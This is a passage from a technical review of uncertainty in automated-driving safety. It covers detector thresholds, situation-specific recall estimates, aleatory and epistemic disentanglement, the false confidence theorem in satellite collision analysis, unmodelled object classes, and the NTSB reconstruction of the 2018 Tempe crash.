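A detector's uncertainty estimate would be easier to use separately from a model of the environment if a given value always meant the same thing. Patel and Jung (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, using detectors that find cars in lidar data. They trained ensembles of four networks on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They measured uncertainty by how much the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differed, and by how low the networks' confidence scores were for the car's existence.

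The system discards any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Patel and Jung chose the threshold in one condition so that, averaged over frames, at most a set share of accepted detections would be wrong, then used the same threshold in another condition. The table shows some of the changes they found. The ranking score is the chance that a wrong detection gets a higher uncertainty than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

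| Change of condition | Wrong detections before discarding | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI, with a different detector | 35% → 55% | 0.749 → 0.905 |

The uncertainty value ranked detections as well in rain as in clear weather. But with a threshold chosen to keep the share of wrong detections among accepted ones to at most 10%, that share rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, which checking the ranking alone would not have revealed.

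These results assume that every frame is independent evidence, but nuScenes frames half a second apart show mostly the same cars. Under that assumption, 168 of 240 tests were conclusive about whether the threshold still met its limit. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of frames, only 5 tests were conclusive, and in all 5 the threshold still met a 10% limit. To show that a threshold meets a 1% limit, they would need at least 299 independent recordings to choose it and 368 to test it, for each condition. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

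The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that conditions matter, and collecting enough data to model them is expensive. The rainy recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the change. The 1% limit applies to false detections, and meeting it can mean discarding real cars. The transferred thresholds that met the limit, counted by frame, kept at most 29% of the correct detections.

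### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (August 2026) take a middle position by modelling the environment jointly with one component at a time. They consider a single statistical model of a whole vehicle too hard to build and maintain, because it would have to capture every relevant dependency. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as "foggy and twilight", and keeps subjective-logic opinions on how often each situation occurs and how well the component performs in it. It then uses the deduction rule to combine these into an overall opinion.

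The vehicle's situation may be uncertain. If it estimates an 80% chance of clear air and a 20% chance of fog, and the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 to the miss count for clear air and 0.2 to the miss count for fog.

In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates approached the known failure rates. Herd and colleagues then tested a camera detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a driving dataset with labels for weather and time of day.

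| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

If the recall in foggy twilight were really 65%, the chance of finding 5 or fewer of 22 people would be less than one in 10,000. This assumes the 22 cases are independent, but several of the people may have been in the same picture.

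Combining the situations gave the same overall recall as pooling the images, 0.653, but about 21 times as much uncertainty. The averages agree because the calculation weighted each situation by how common it was in the images. For one detector and an unchanged mix of conditions, splitting the data by situation doesn't improve the average. It helps when the mix changes or when the vehicle has to act in a particular situation. If a fifth of the people were in foggy twilight and the rest in clear daylight, the expected recall would be 0.57.

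The estimates depend on labelling the situations correctly. Herd and colleagues simulated labelling errors by moving some of the clear-day results into other situations, and concluded that such errors mainly make the situations look more alike, without making the estimates falsely precise. This seems not to hold for rare situations. By their own formulas, moving a tenth of the clear-day results into foggy twilight would raise the estimated recall there from 0.25 to 0.63 and reduce its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.004. A poor fog sensor could therefore make the detector look good and well tested in fog.

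As with the tables of a Bayesian network, adding conditions soon leaves too little data for each situation. The test included only one case of a truck on a foggy night. Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work, so they don't test the two-detector problem. Solving it would require each detector to pass on its estimate for every situation. A safety reasoner that received only each detector's overall average would again calculate 0.0031.

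### Can a network separate the two uncertainties itself?

The environment and the model's errors would be easier to model separately if a network's output showed how much of its uncertainty came from a blurred scene and how much from gaps in its training. Researchers try to get this information by splitting the uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic parts. These parts don't correspond neatly to environmental and AI uncertainty, but a useful split would at least suggest whether more training data could help.

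*probly* (2026) describes a standard way to split an ensemble's uncertainty using entropy. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 at a probability of 50%. The entropy of the networks' average prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average of their separate entropies is the aleatory part. The difference is the epistemic part, which reflects how much the networks disagree.

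| Chance of a pedestrian according to two networks | Total | Aleatory | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 1% and 99% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

For a measurement such as distance, *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses variances instead. If three networks estimate 9, 10 and 11 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 m, the aleatory variance is 0.36 m² and the epistemic variance is 0.67 m².

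With entropy, the aleatory and epistemic parts of uncertainty can't vary independently. Their total for a yes-or-no question is at most 1 bit, so if fog raises the aleatory part to 0.9, the epistemic part can't exceed 0.1, however unfamiliar fog is to the networks. The possible causes of this entanglement listed in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) include the form of the measures, the way networks learn, and the tendency of epistemic uncertainty to vanish in very large models.

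Estimates of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty have often been hard to separate in experiments. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) reported that each estimate affects the other, with the aleatory estimate affected most. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a large benchmark from 2024 found rank correlations of at least 0.88 between the two on a standard set of small photographs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the images by either estimate gives the same order. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the correlation reached 0.91 for one method.

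Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can be highly correlated and still be correct. If foggy pictures are both blurry and rare in the training data, both kinds really are higher in fog. A better test is to change one kind and see whether the estimate of the other stays the same. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* on an ensemble trained from scratch on a large image collection. The ensemble's epistemic estimates passed, but its aleatory estimates failed.

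Pretraining a network can also make its estimates of epistemic uncertainty track aleatory uncertainty. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, the correlation between estimated epistemic uncertainty and actual aleatory uncertainty was 0.31 for a network trained from scratch and 0.985 for one pretrained on other data. This is a concern for driving, where pretraining is common. The detectors in the stop-sign and CUBICS studies were all pretrained.

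Other results are more encouraging. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.048 between the two estimates for an object detector on video of moving people and vehicles. Low correlation doesn't show that each estimate measures what it should, because two meaningless numbers would also be uncorrelated. The study provides some evidence that they do, since aleatory uncertainty was higher for poorly placed bounding boxes and epistemic uncertainty fell as the models got larger. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains the two estimates through separate parts of the network, one on prediction errors and the other on ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced their correlation on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse.

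The most direct test so far dates from August 2026. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods on 13 datasets for which they had generated the answers themselves, so they could calculate the true uncertainty. For a predicted number, they divide the expected squared error into three terms:

expected squared error = noise + spread of plausible true values + (centre of those values − prediction)²

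The first term is aleatory and the other two are epistemic, the last being the network's bias. Suppose the noise in a distance reading contributes 0.36 m², the data leave a spread of 0.25 m², and the network's estimate is 1 m from the centre of the plausible values. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.25 + 1² = 1.25 m², but a method that captures only the spread would give 0.25 m².

Wizgall and colleagues found that most methods also follow the spread more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the truth. The datasets were tables of numbers, so the ranking may not hold for camera images. Still, the finding fits the drive at 25 mph, where five detectors agreed on a wrong answer. An entropy split would have put both parts near zero.

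### Difficulties that any system would face

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers blame AI for many problems that come from the open environment. Nobody can list every situation a vehicle will meet, whether its software is learned or written by hand. They want safety analysis to separate these general risks from those specific to AI, such as gaps in the training data or outputs that change sharply after a tiny change in an input image.

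Their example is a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles. The engineers first analyse how the vehicle should behave, without considering how its software works. They find that the specification omits hidden areas where people might be, so a hand-written program that followed it would fail too. They add hidden areas to the specification and require the vehicle to respond to people who may be there. They consider the learned components only after that, and these now need training data with labelled hidden areas.

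The argument affects the choice of remedy. If fog stops light from a pedestrian reaching the camera, more foggy training pictures can't restore the missing information, but slowing down or adding another sensor may help. If the outline is visible in the image and the network misses it, more training may be enough. The 20% miss rate in fog doesn't show how many misses come from each problem.

It's a weaker argument for calculating the two uncertainties separately. Nolte and colleagues accept that an open environment also makes AI problems harder, for instance because it's difficult to tell whether the training data are representative. The covariance formula applies to any two detectors, learned or not, so replacing one of the shuttle's detectors with a hand-written program wouldn't remove the covariance if fog impaired that program too. Their position paper uses a hypothetical example and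 doesn't measure how much of the risk would remain without AI.

### An experiment to measure the gain

None of these studies measures the quantity that the shared-cause calculation predicts, which is how often two detectors miss the same pedestrian. Researchers could measure this by fitting a test vehicle with two detectors and recording 2,000 separate encounters with dummies at known positions, 400 of them in fog. With the shuttle's rates, multiplying the averages gives about 6 expected joint misses, while the shared-cause calculation gives about 17. If the hidden split between thin and dense fog were real, the expected number would be about 26.

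The researchers would then give four safety reasoners the same earlier test data and replay the new recordings to each. The first multiplies the average miss rates. The second uses separate miss rates for each kind of weather and assumes the detectors are otherwise independent. The third also learns from past joint misses. The fourth assumes nothing about how the errors are related and uses the upper limit of 0.056. The new recordings should contain a different share of fog from the earlier data, and the stakes should be high enough for the four to make different decisions.

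The researchers would adjust each reasoner to allow the same number of collisions, then compare how often each one stopped needlessly. If the first did as well as the others, joint modelling would have brought no benefit in these conditions. If the second matched the third, engineers could keep a separate model for each detector, as long as every model used the same list of conditions.

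## Can a probability stand for ignorance?

A joint model assigns one probability to tomorrow's fog, which is mostly aleatory, and another to the detector's unknown miss rate, which is epistemic, then combines them as if they were the same kind of uncertainty. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) use satellite collision warnings to argue that representing epistemic uncertainty with probabilities can be unsafe.

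### Worse tracking, lower risk

When a satellite is about to pass close to another object, its operator has to decide whether to move the satellite. Tracking data give an estimated position for each object at the moment of closest approach. Only the two coordinates perpendicular to the direction of approach matter, and the objects collide if the true distance between their centres is less than their combined radius R.

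Suppose R is 20 m, the best estimate is a direct hit, and the error is normal with the same standard deviation S in both directions. The computed probability of a collision is then

P = 1 − exp(−R² / 2S²)

The table also gives the probability when the best estimate is a miss by 100 m.

| Standard deviation | Estimated direct hit | Estimated miss by 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 39% | 0.001% |
| 70 m | 4% | 1.5% |
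| 200 m | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 m | 0.005% | 0.005% |

In the last row, the data are so poor that even when the estimate points to a direct hit, the computed probability of a collision is only one in 20,000. Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution. As the data get worse, the probability spreads over a larger area while the objects stay the same size, so less of it falls on the small disc that represents a collision.

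Balch and his co-authors point out that the same arithmetic would be right if the orbits themselves varied. If a tumbling satellite is certain to collide unless its thruster moves it, and the thruster can only push it in a random direction, a harder push makes a miss more likely. Tracking the satellite with a worse radar doesn't change its path, so it doesn't make a miss more likely.

### What a fixed threshold misses

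Operators know that collision probabilities are usually tiny, so they set low alarm thresholds. Balch and colleagues tested a threshold used by a NASA team, which treated any probability above 0.044% as high risk. They assumed a true head-on collision, simulated the estimates that tracking would produce, and counted how often the computed probability exceeded the threshold. The results below are for a combined radius of 20 m.

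| Standard deviation | Head-on collisions that raise the alarm |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 91.2% |
| 400 m | 64.8% |
| Above 675 m | None |

A short derivation gives the same figures. When S is much larger than R, the computed probability is roughly (R² / 2S²) · exp(−D² / 2S²), where D is the estimated miss distance. In a true head-on collision, the exponential term is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that the computed probability exceeds a threshold T is therefore about 1 − 2T · S² / R², or zero if that is negative.

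A lower threshold helps, but the right one depends on the quality of the data. To detect 99% of head-on collisions, the operator would need a threshold of 0.005% when the tracking error is 200 m and 0.00005% when it is 2,000 m. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, applied the same formula to the tracking errors of three NASA missions from 2021 to 2024. With a threshold of 0.01%, the average chance of detecting a head-on collision was 71%, 39% and 70% for the three missions. Lowering the threshold for all three would raise these figures but leave them unequal.

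### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to additivity. The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to one, so weak evidence for a collision turns into strong belief that there won't be one. Their theorem generalizes this result.

Let θ be the true value of one or more real-valued quantities, and let a method turn data x into a probability distribution over the possible values. Assume that for almost all data, this distribution has a density with a finite maximum. Then for every θ, and for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A such that

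θ ∉ A and P_θ(Bel_x(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p

The set A represents the proposition that the true value is in A, which is false because θ lies outside A. Bel_x(A) is the probability the method assigns to this proposition given the data x. P_θ measures how often an event occurs across datasets when the true value is fixed at θ. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.99, for example, there is a false proposition that gets a probability of at least 95% in at least 99% of datasets.

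To prove this, we choose a height η such that the density's maximum stays below η with probability at least p. We then take a region B around θ with volume α/η, and call everything outside it A. Whenever the density stays below η, it assigns B a probability of at most α, and therefore assigns A at least 1 − α.

For example, if the error in the shuttle's distance estimate is normal with a standard deviation of 0.6 m, and the engineers start with all distances equally plausible, the probability density never exceeds about 0.66 per metre, so a strip 7.4 cm wide always holds less than 5% of the probability. If a pedestrian stands exactly 9 m away, the statement "the pedestrian is not within 3.7 cm of 9 m" is false, yet its probability is above 95% whatever the detector reports.

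No engineer would base a braking decision on that statement, and the theorem doesn't show that the false proposition will be one that matters. It also gives no way to find the proposition in advance, because A depends on the unknown θ. The theorem doesn't cover a short list of possibilities such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", because such a list has no arbitrarily small regions around the truth.

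### Beliefs with a guaranteed error rate

As a remedy, Balch and colleagues adopt a criterion from earlier work by Martin and Liu. For every false proposition A and every α,

P_θ(Bel_x(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α

Under this criterion, a false proposition may get a belief of 95% or more in at most 5% of datasets. Belief functions can meet the criterion because they can leave support uncommitted, but many don't. A belief function that is only slightly non-additive can be almost as misleading as a probability.

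An ordinary confidence region does meet it. Any statement that holds throughout the 95% region gets a belief of 95%, and any other statement gets none. For satellites, Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the two ellipsoids come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations contains the true position about 99.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the two fails to do so is at most 0.227%, even if the tracking errors are related, so the chance of missing a collision is also at most 0.227%. This limit assumes normally distributed errors with no systematic bias.

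*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) describes a finer-grained version, in which a statement is as plausible as the most plausible value that would make it true. For the satellites, the plausibility of a position at distance d from the estimate can be the chance of a tracking error of at least d, which is exp(−d² / 2S²). Belief in "no collision" is then one minus the plausibility of the most plausible colliding position, which is 80 m from the estimate when the estimated miss is 100 m.

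| Standard deviation | Probability of no collision | Belief in no collision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 99.999% | 99.97% |
| 70 m | 98.5% | 48% |
| 200 m | 99.6% | 8% |
| 2,000 m | 99.995% | 0.08% |

Belief in a collision is zero in every row because the estimated position is a miss. Poor data therefore lead to little belief either way. The error guarantee follows from the definition. If a collision is coming, the true position is one of the colliding ones, so belief in "no collision" can reach 95% only when the true position has a plausibility of 5% or less, which happens in 5% of cases.

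### Which propositions are affected?

Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found severe cases of false confidence, mostly where the quantity of interest is a non-linear function of several others. Statisticians have often called the theorem obvious and harmless, since anyone can construct a false proposition with high probability by excluding a very small set of possibilities that contains the truth. Carmichael and Williams agree that the mere existence of such propositions is no cause for alarm, but the severe cases they found exclude far more than a very small set.

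One of their examples is the ratio of two averages whose true values are 0.1 and 0.01, so the true ratio is 10. They simulated datasets with 100 measurements of each quantity and a standard deviation of 1. In more than 80% of the datasets, the Bayesian analysis gave at most a 5% chance that the ratio was between 6 and 14. A vehicle's time to collision is also a ratio, distance divided by closing speed, and could have the same problem when the closing speed is small compared with its measurement error.

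Martin's 2024 paper proves that a class of propositions have this problem when the errors are normal and the prior is flat. The class includes the complement of any bounded convex region when the truth lies on the region's edge, such as "no collision" when two objects just touch. In his two-dimensional example, the false proposition always gets a probability of at least about 61%. He conjectures that all non-linear propositions have at least a mild form of the problem, but considers the severity an open question.

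*Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) proves that a class of other propositions is safe, which Martin describes as basically the linear ones. One example is "the pedestrian is at least 7.7 m away", if the detector's distance error is normal with a known spread. If that proposition is false, it gets a probability of 95% or more at most 5% of the time. The problem therefore doesn't affect the shuttle's basic braking question, but "nobody is inside this patch of the path" is the same kind of proposition as "no collision".

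An additive distribution can still be reliable for some questions. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, build a distribution directly for the distance between the satellites, so that its intervals contain the true distance as often as they should. They simulated satellites just close enough to collide, with a combined radius of 2 and a true distance of 1.99. Their distribution put more than 95% on "no collision" in only 5% of datasets, while the flat-prior Bayesian answer did so increasingly often as the noise grew. In one dataset, with an estimated distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, their confidence in a collision was 22%, compared with just under 5% for the Bayesian answer.

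This protection covers statements about intervals of distance, but the theorem still applies to other statements. An engineer with a new question may have to build a new distribution, whereas a single joint distribution was attractive because it was supposed to work for every question.

### The case for the low probability

A Bayesian can reply that the operator needs to know how likely a collision is, given the estimate, whereas the simulations measure how often the alarm sounds, given a collision. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare the situation to two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows only that both cars are somewhere in it is right to think they probably aren't side by side.

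An invented example shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that in a million encounters, the true relative positions are spread evenly over a square of 20 by 20 km. The two objects in each encounter have a combined radius of 20 m, and the error in their estimated relative position has a standard deviation of 2,000 m. About three of the encounters are collisions. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, a Bayesian will manoeuvre whenever the computed probability of collision is above 0.001%.

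| Rule | Manoeuvres | Average collisions missed | Total harm, in manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never manoeuvre | 0 | 3.1 | 314,000 |
| Bayesian threshold of 0.001% | 101,000 | 0.6 | 164,000 |
| Manoeuvre if a collision lies within the 95% region | 190,000 | 0.2 | 205,000 |

The fixed threshold of 0.044% never triggers a warning here, so it does as badly as having no warnings at all. But this failure comes from the choice of threshold. A Bayesian who sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a collision against that of a manoeuvre does better than the rule with the guarantee. If a collision were only 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, the best policy would be never to manoeuvre.

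Even when the computed probability of a collision is low, a Bayesian can also consider getting better data before acting. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre and its computed probability is 0.005%, ignoring the warning has an expected harm half that of a manoeuvre. A new measurement accurate to 20 m would remove nearly all of that expected harm, because it would almost always show that the objects will miss. The measurement is therefore worth taking even if it is nearly half as bad as a manoeuvre.

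Hejduk and colleagues don't treat the question as settled. They classify a low collision probability calculated from poor data as "no conclusion", but recommend manoeuvring only when there is clear evidence of danger. Manoeuvres have their own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and operators already accept the risk of about 95% of potential collisions because the debris is too small to track.

Guarantees can also require far more manoeuvres. Two days before closest approach, the usual threshold of 0.01% flagged 48 of about 11,000 past encounters, while a rule based on 95% regions flagged 364. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, estimate that a three-standard-deviation rule would produce 75 to 90 alerts a year for each spacecraft at altitudes of 600 to 800 km, compared with one or two under the usual threshold. They also found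 that dilution could change the decision only about once a year per spacecraft at those altitudes. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) still bases its requirements on the collision probability.

### Where the prior comes from

The Bayesian rule does better in the invented example because the true positions are in fact spread evenly. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), which sides with the critics, accepts that false confidence does not arise when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the prior probabilities meet that condition.

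A probability is a doubtful way to represent ignorance about satellite collisions. Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation implicitly assumes that, beforehand, every relative position on an infinite plane is equally likely. This assumption does not come from records of past encounters. When Morris and colleagues tried to fit a better prior to data from the Hubble Space Telescope, the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, also find that the usual probability can be badly biased, and they draw conclusions directly about the miss distance instead.

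Rules with a guaranteed detection rate need no such prior, and operators can make them less strict. Morris and colleagues describe a rule under which a spacecraft manoeuvres unless the plausibility of a direct hit falls below α. The rule misses a share α of direct hits, whatever the quality of the tracking. With α at 0.01%, they preliminarily estimate that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as now. With α at 10%, it would still catch 90% of direct hits, more than the present threshold catches for any of the three missions. Operators still need some idea of how common collisions are to choose α sensibly.

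### From satellites to a pedestrian detector

The theorem applies wherever a system has a bounded density for a continuous quantity, such as a pedestrian's estimated position or the unknown detection rate in fog. The practical danger found with satellites extends to driving only by analogy, and there are reasons to expect it to be weaker there.

Dilution depends on the ratio S / R, and Balch and colleagues say that values above ten are typical for satellites. Suppose the shuttle hits anyone whose centre is within 1.5 m of a given point on its path. With its 0.5% threshold for stopping, it would stop for about 99% of people standing at that point if the position error had a standard deviation of 2 m, and for about 91% at 4.5 m. It would fail to stop for almost everyone only when the standard deviation reached 15 m. The 4 m bound on the distance error in fog corresponds to a standard deviation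 of roughly 2 m, so dilution would hardly affect whether the shuttle stops for a pedestrian the detector has already found.

Spreads can be larger when a vehicle predicts where people will be several seconds later. Part of that spread reflects real variation in what people do next, as with the faulty thruster, so a low probability may be correct. Only the part that comes from poor knowledge produces false confidence, and a network's estimates often don't separate the two.

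Priors may also be better for vehicles than for satellites. Operators can count how often people stand in a shuttle's path in the area where it runs, but satellite collisions are too rare for counts to give a useful prior.

S is also harder to trust for a learned detector than for a satellite. The satellite analyses treat S as known from the sensors' measured errors, but a detector's S is predicted by the same network whose reliability is in question. If the predicted spread is half the true spread, a region that should contain a pedestrian's position 95% of the time contains it only 53% of the time. Belief functions computed from that spread lose their guarantee in the same way, so non-additivity doesn't protect against a wrong S. Conformal sets are based on past errors instead, but their guarantee requires the new case to resemble the old ones.

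Engineers could test the analogy by placing dummies at known positions in a vehicle's path and repeating each run with progressively worse data, for example by thinning the lidar points or blurring the images. The scene would stay the same, so any fall in the computed collision probability would come from the worse data. They would record the reported spread, the actual error and whether the vehicle stopped. If the vehicle failed to stop more often as the reported spread grew, and the reported spreads matched the actual errors, dilution would be the likely cause. If the spreads were too small, the problem would be ordinary overconfidence, and both approaches would need better error estimates first.

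The same recordings could show whether a guarantee is worth having. Engineers would tune a Bayesian rule and a region-based rule to cause the same number of needless stops on ordinary journeys, then compare how many dummies each missed at each level of data quality. To support a claim that the system gives "path clear" a belief of 95% or more in fewer than 5% of true conflicts, they would need at least 59 independent conflicts in each condition without such an error. They would also measure the distribution of S / R in ordinary driving logs. If S / R seldom exceeded three for the objects that mattered, a probability with a sensible threshold would probably be adequate for this purpose.

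## What happens when the situation is not in the model?

Even a well-chosen risk threshold applies only to the accidents a model can describe. Suppose someone rides an electric scooter through the shuttle's car park at 6 m/s. The shuttle's engineers planned for pedestrians, cyclists and posts but forgot about scooters. A rider stands upright like a pedestrian and moves as fast as a cyclist. This is ontological uncertainty, because something relevant is missing from the model.

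### Every representation starts from a list

Engineers have to decide what can occur before they can use any of the representations.

| Representation | What engineers list first | What happens with the scooter rider |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Every possible outcome | The probabilities of pedestrian, cyclist and post still add up to one |
| Sets | The conditions under which a bound holds | The rider's true position can lie outside the set |
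| Belief functions | The classes that can receive mass | Even "not known" means a pedestrian, a cyclist or a post |
| Ontology | Classes and relations | No named class fits, so few axioms apply |
| Shared record | The uncertainties that get an entry | There is no entry, which looks the same as no risk |

More data won't fix a probability model that omits a possibility. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility explains the data. An omitted possibility has a prior of zero, so its probability stays zero after any number of observations.

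A bound fails more abruptly. The shuttle's safety reasoner uses a maximum walking speed of 1.5 m/s, so it calculates that the shuttle needs about 9.9 m to stop for someone coming towards it. A scooter rider covers 13 m in the 2.2 seconds the shuttle takes to stop, which raises the distance needed to 19.7 m. If the detector reports the rider at 12 m, the set of possible distances runs from 10.8 to 13.2 m. All of these exceed 9.9 m, so the reasoner does not brake yet, although it is already too late to stop in time.

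### A class for everything else

The simplest remedy is to add a class called "unknown". Gansch and Adee do this in a small Bayesian network for a camera that recognizes cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of objects are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The classifier reports "none" for 4.5% of cars, 4.5% of pedestrians and 70% of unknown objects. When it reports "none", the probability that the object is unknown is therefore 0.07 / 0.1105, or about 63%. A safety reasoner could slow the vehicle on that basis.

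The weakness is in the table's row for unknown objects. Nobody can measure how a classifier responds to objects nobody has thought of, so someone has to guess the numbers. Gansch and Adee's row gives a zero chance that the classifier calls an unknown object a car, so a report of "car" rules out anything unknown. The row adds up to only 0.9 instead of 1. If the missing 0.1 belonged under "car", a report of "car" would leave a 1.8% chance that the object is unknown.

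An "unknown" class also doesn't describe how its members behave. The safety reasoner still needs a prediction of whether the object will stay where it is or move into the road, so the engineers have to choose a default.

### Contradictions as a warning

Conflict between sources can also signal that a situation is not in the model. Smets's transferable belief model, which uses belief functions, keeps this conflict as mass on the empty set. Suppose the camera gives the scooter rider a mass of 0.9 for "pedestrian" because of the upright shape, and a radar gives 0.9 for "cyclist" because of the speed. Each leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The conflict is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is high enough to suggest that no class on the list fits. However, if both sensors made the same mistake, there would be no conflict, and a faulty radar could produce the same 0.81 for an ordinary pedestrian.

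The equivalent signal for sets is an empty overlap. Suppose the detector measures the rider's distance correctly every 0.2 seconds, and the rider is coming straight at the shuttle.

| Time | Distances allowed by earlier readings | Distances allowed by the new reading | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 9.5 to 12.5 m | 8.6 to 11.0 m | 9.5 to 11.0 m |
| 0.4 s | 8.2 to 10.3 m | 6.4 to 8.8 m | 8.2 to 8.8 m |
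| 0.6 s | 6.9 to 8.1 m | 4.2 to 6.6 m | None |

After 0.6 seconds, no distance is consistent with all the readings, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. By then the rider is 5.4 m away. Engineers can still search their logs for empty overlaps like this one and find out what caused them.

### Unknown instead of false

Many databases and programs use a closed-world assumption, which means that anything not recorded is treated as false. If a map shows no crosswalk, a program that reasons this way may conclude that nobody will cross. Description logic uses the open-world assumption instead, so a reasoner treats anything unstated as unknown unless it follows from what is stated.

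For the shuttle, an ontology might contain the classes Pedestrian, Cyclist and Post, each a kind of Obstacle. Under the open-world assumption, there can be obstacles of other kinds. If the software records that the object ahead is an obstacle but neither a pedestrian nor a post, the reasoner draws no conclusion about what it is. Engineers can easily remove this openness by accident. The axiom

Obstacle ≡ Pedestrian ⊔ Cyclist ⊔ Post

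where ⊔ means "or", declares the list complete. From the same facts, the reasoner would now conclude that the object is a cyclist.

The open-world assumption prevents some false conclusions, but it doesn't reveal when a situation is missing from the model. The reasoner only fails to prove something, which happens many times in every scene. If the shuttle could drive only when the reasoner proved that nobody would enter its path, it would never drive, because no set of axioms about people supports such a proof. Engineers therefore add defaults, such as "people stay off the road where there is no crosswalk", and each default is a closed-world assumption about one topic.

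### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the current camera image with the training data. It can compare the colours of the images, the values inside the network, or the spread between several networks' outputs. It needs no list of unknown objects, which is its main advantage over an "unknown" class.

Results so far are mixed. Ouattara and colleagues' input check worked on handwritten digits but barely worked on photographs of traffic signs. The five stop-sign detectors agreed even when all of them were wrong. Both tests were small, and neither measured how often these methods prevent accidents.

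Flags are also hard to act on because unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those images and 1% of ordinary ones. Only about one flag in 106 would be correct. At ten images a second, the shuttle would get a false flag every ten seconds on average. Requiring several flags in a row would help if the false ones were independent, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so false flags tend to repeat.

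These detectors also respond to unfamiliar appearance, so they can miss a familiar object that does something unexpected, which is close to what happened in Tempe.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV testing an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk, and the vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's data.

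| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
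| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The sensors detected her early, but two design choices led the system to predict the wrong path. First, it based each prediction partly on a goal that depended on the object's class. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane. Second, although it also used the object's past positions, it discarded them whenever the class changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways.

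The other choice was which objects to give goals. Objects classified as "other" had none, so the system assumed they would stay in place and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, so the system had only their measured speed to predict whether they would cross. It could make that prediction only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, which it never did in Tempe.

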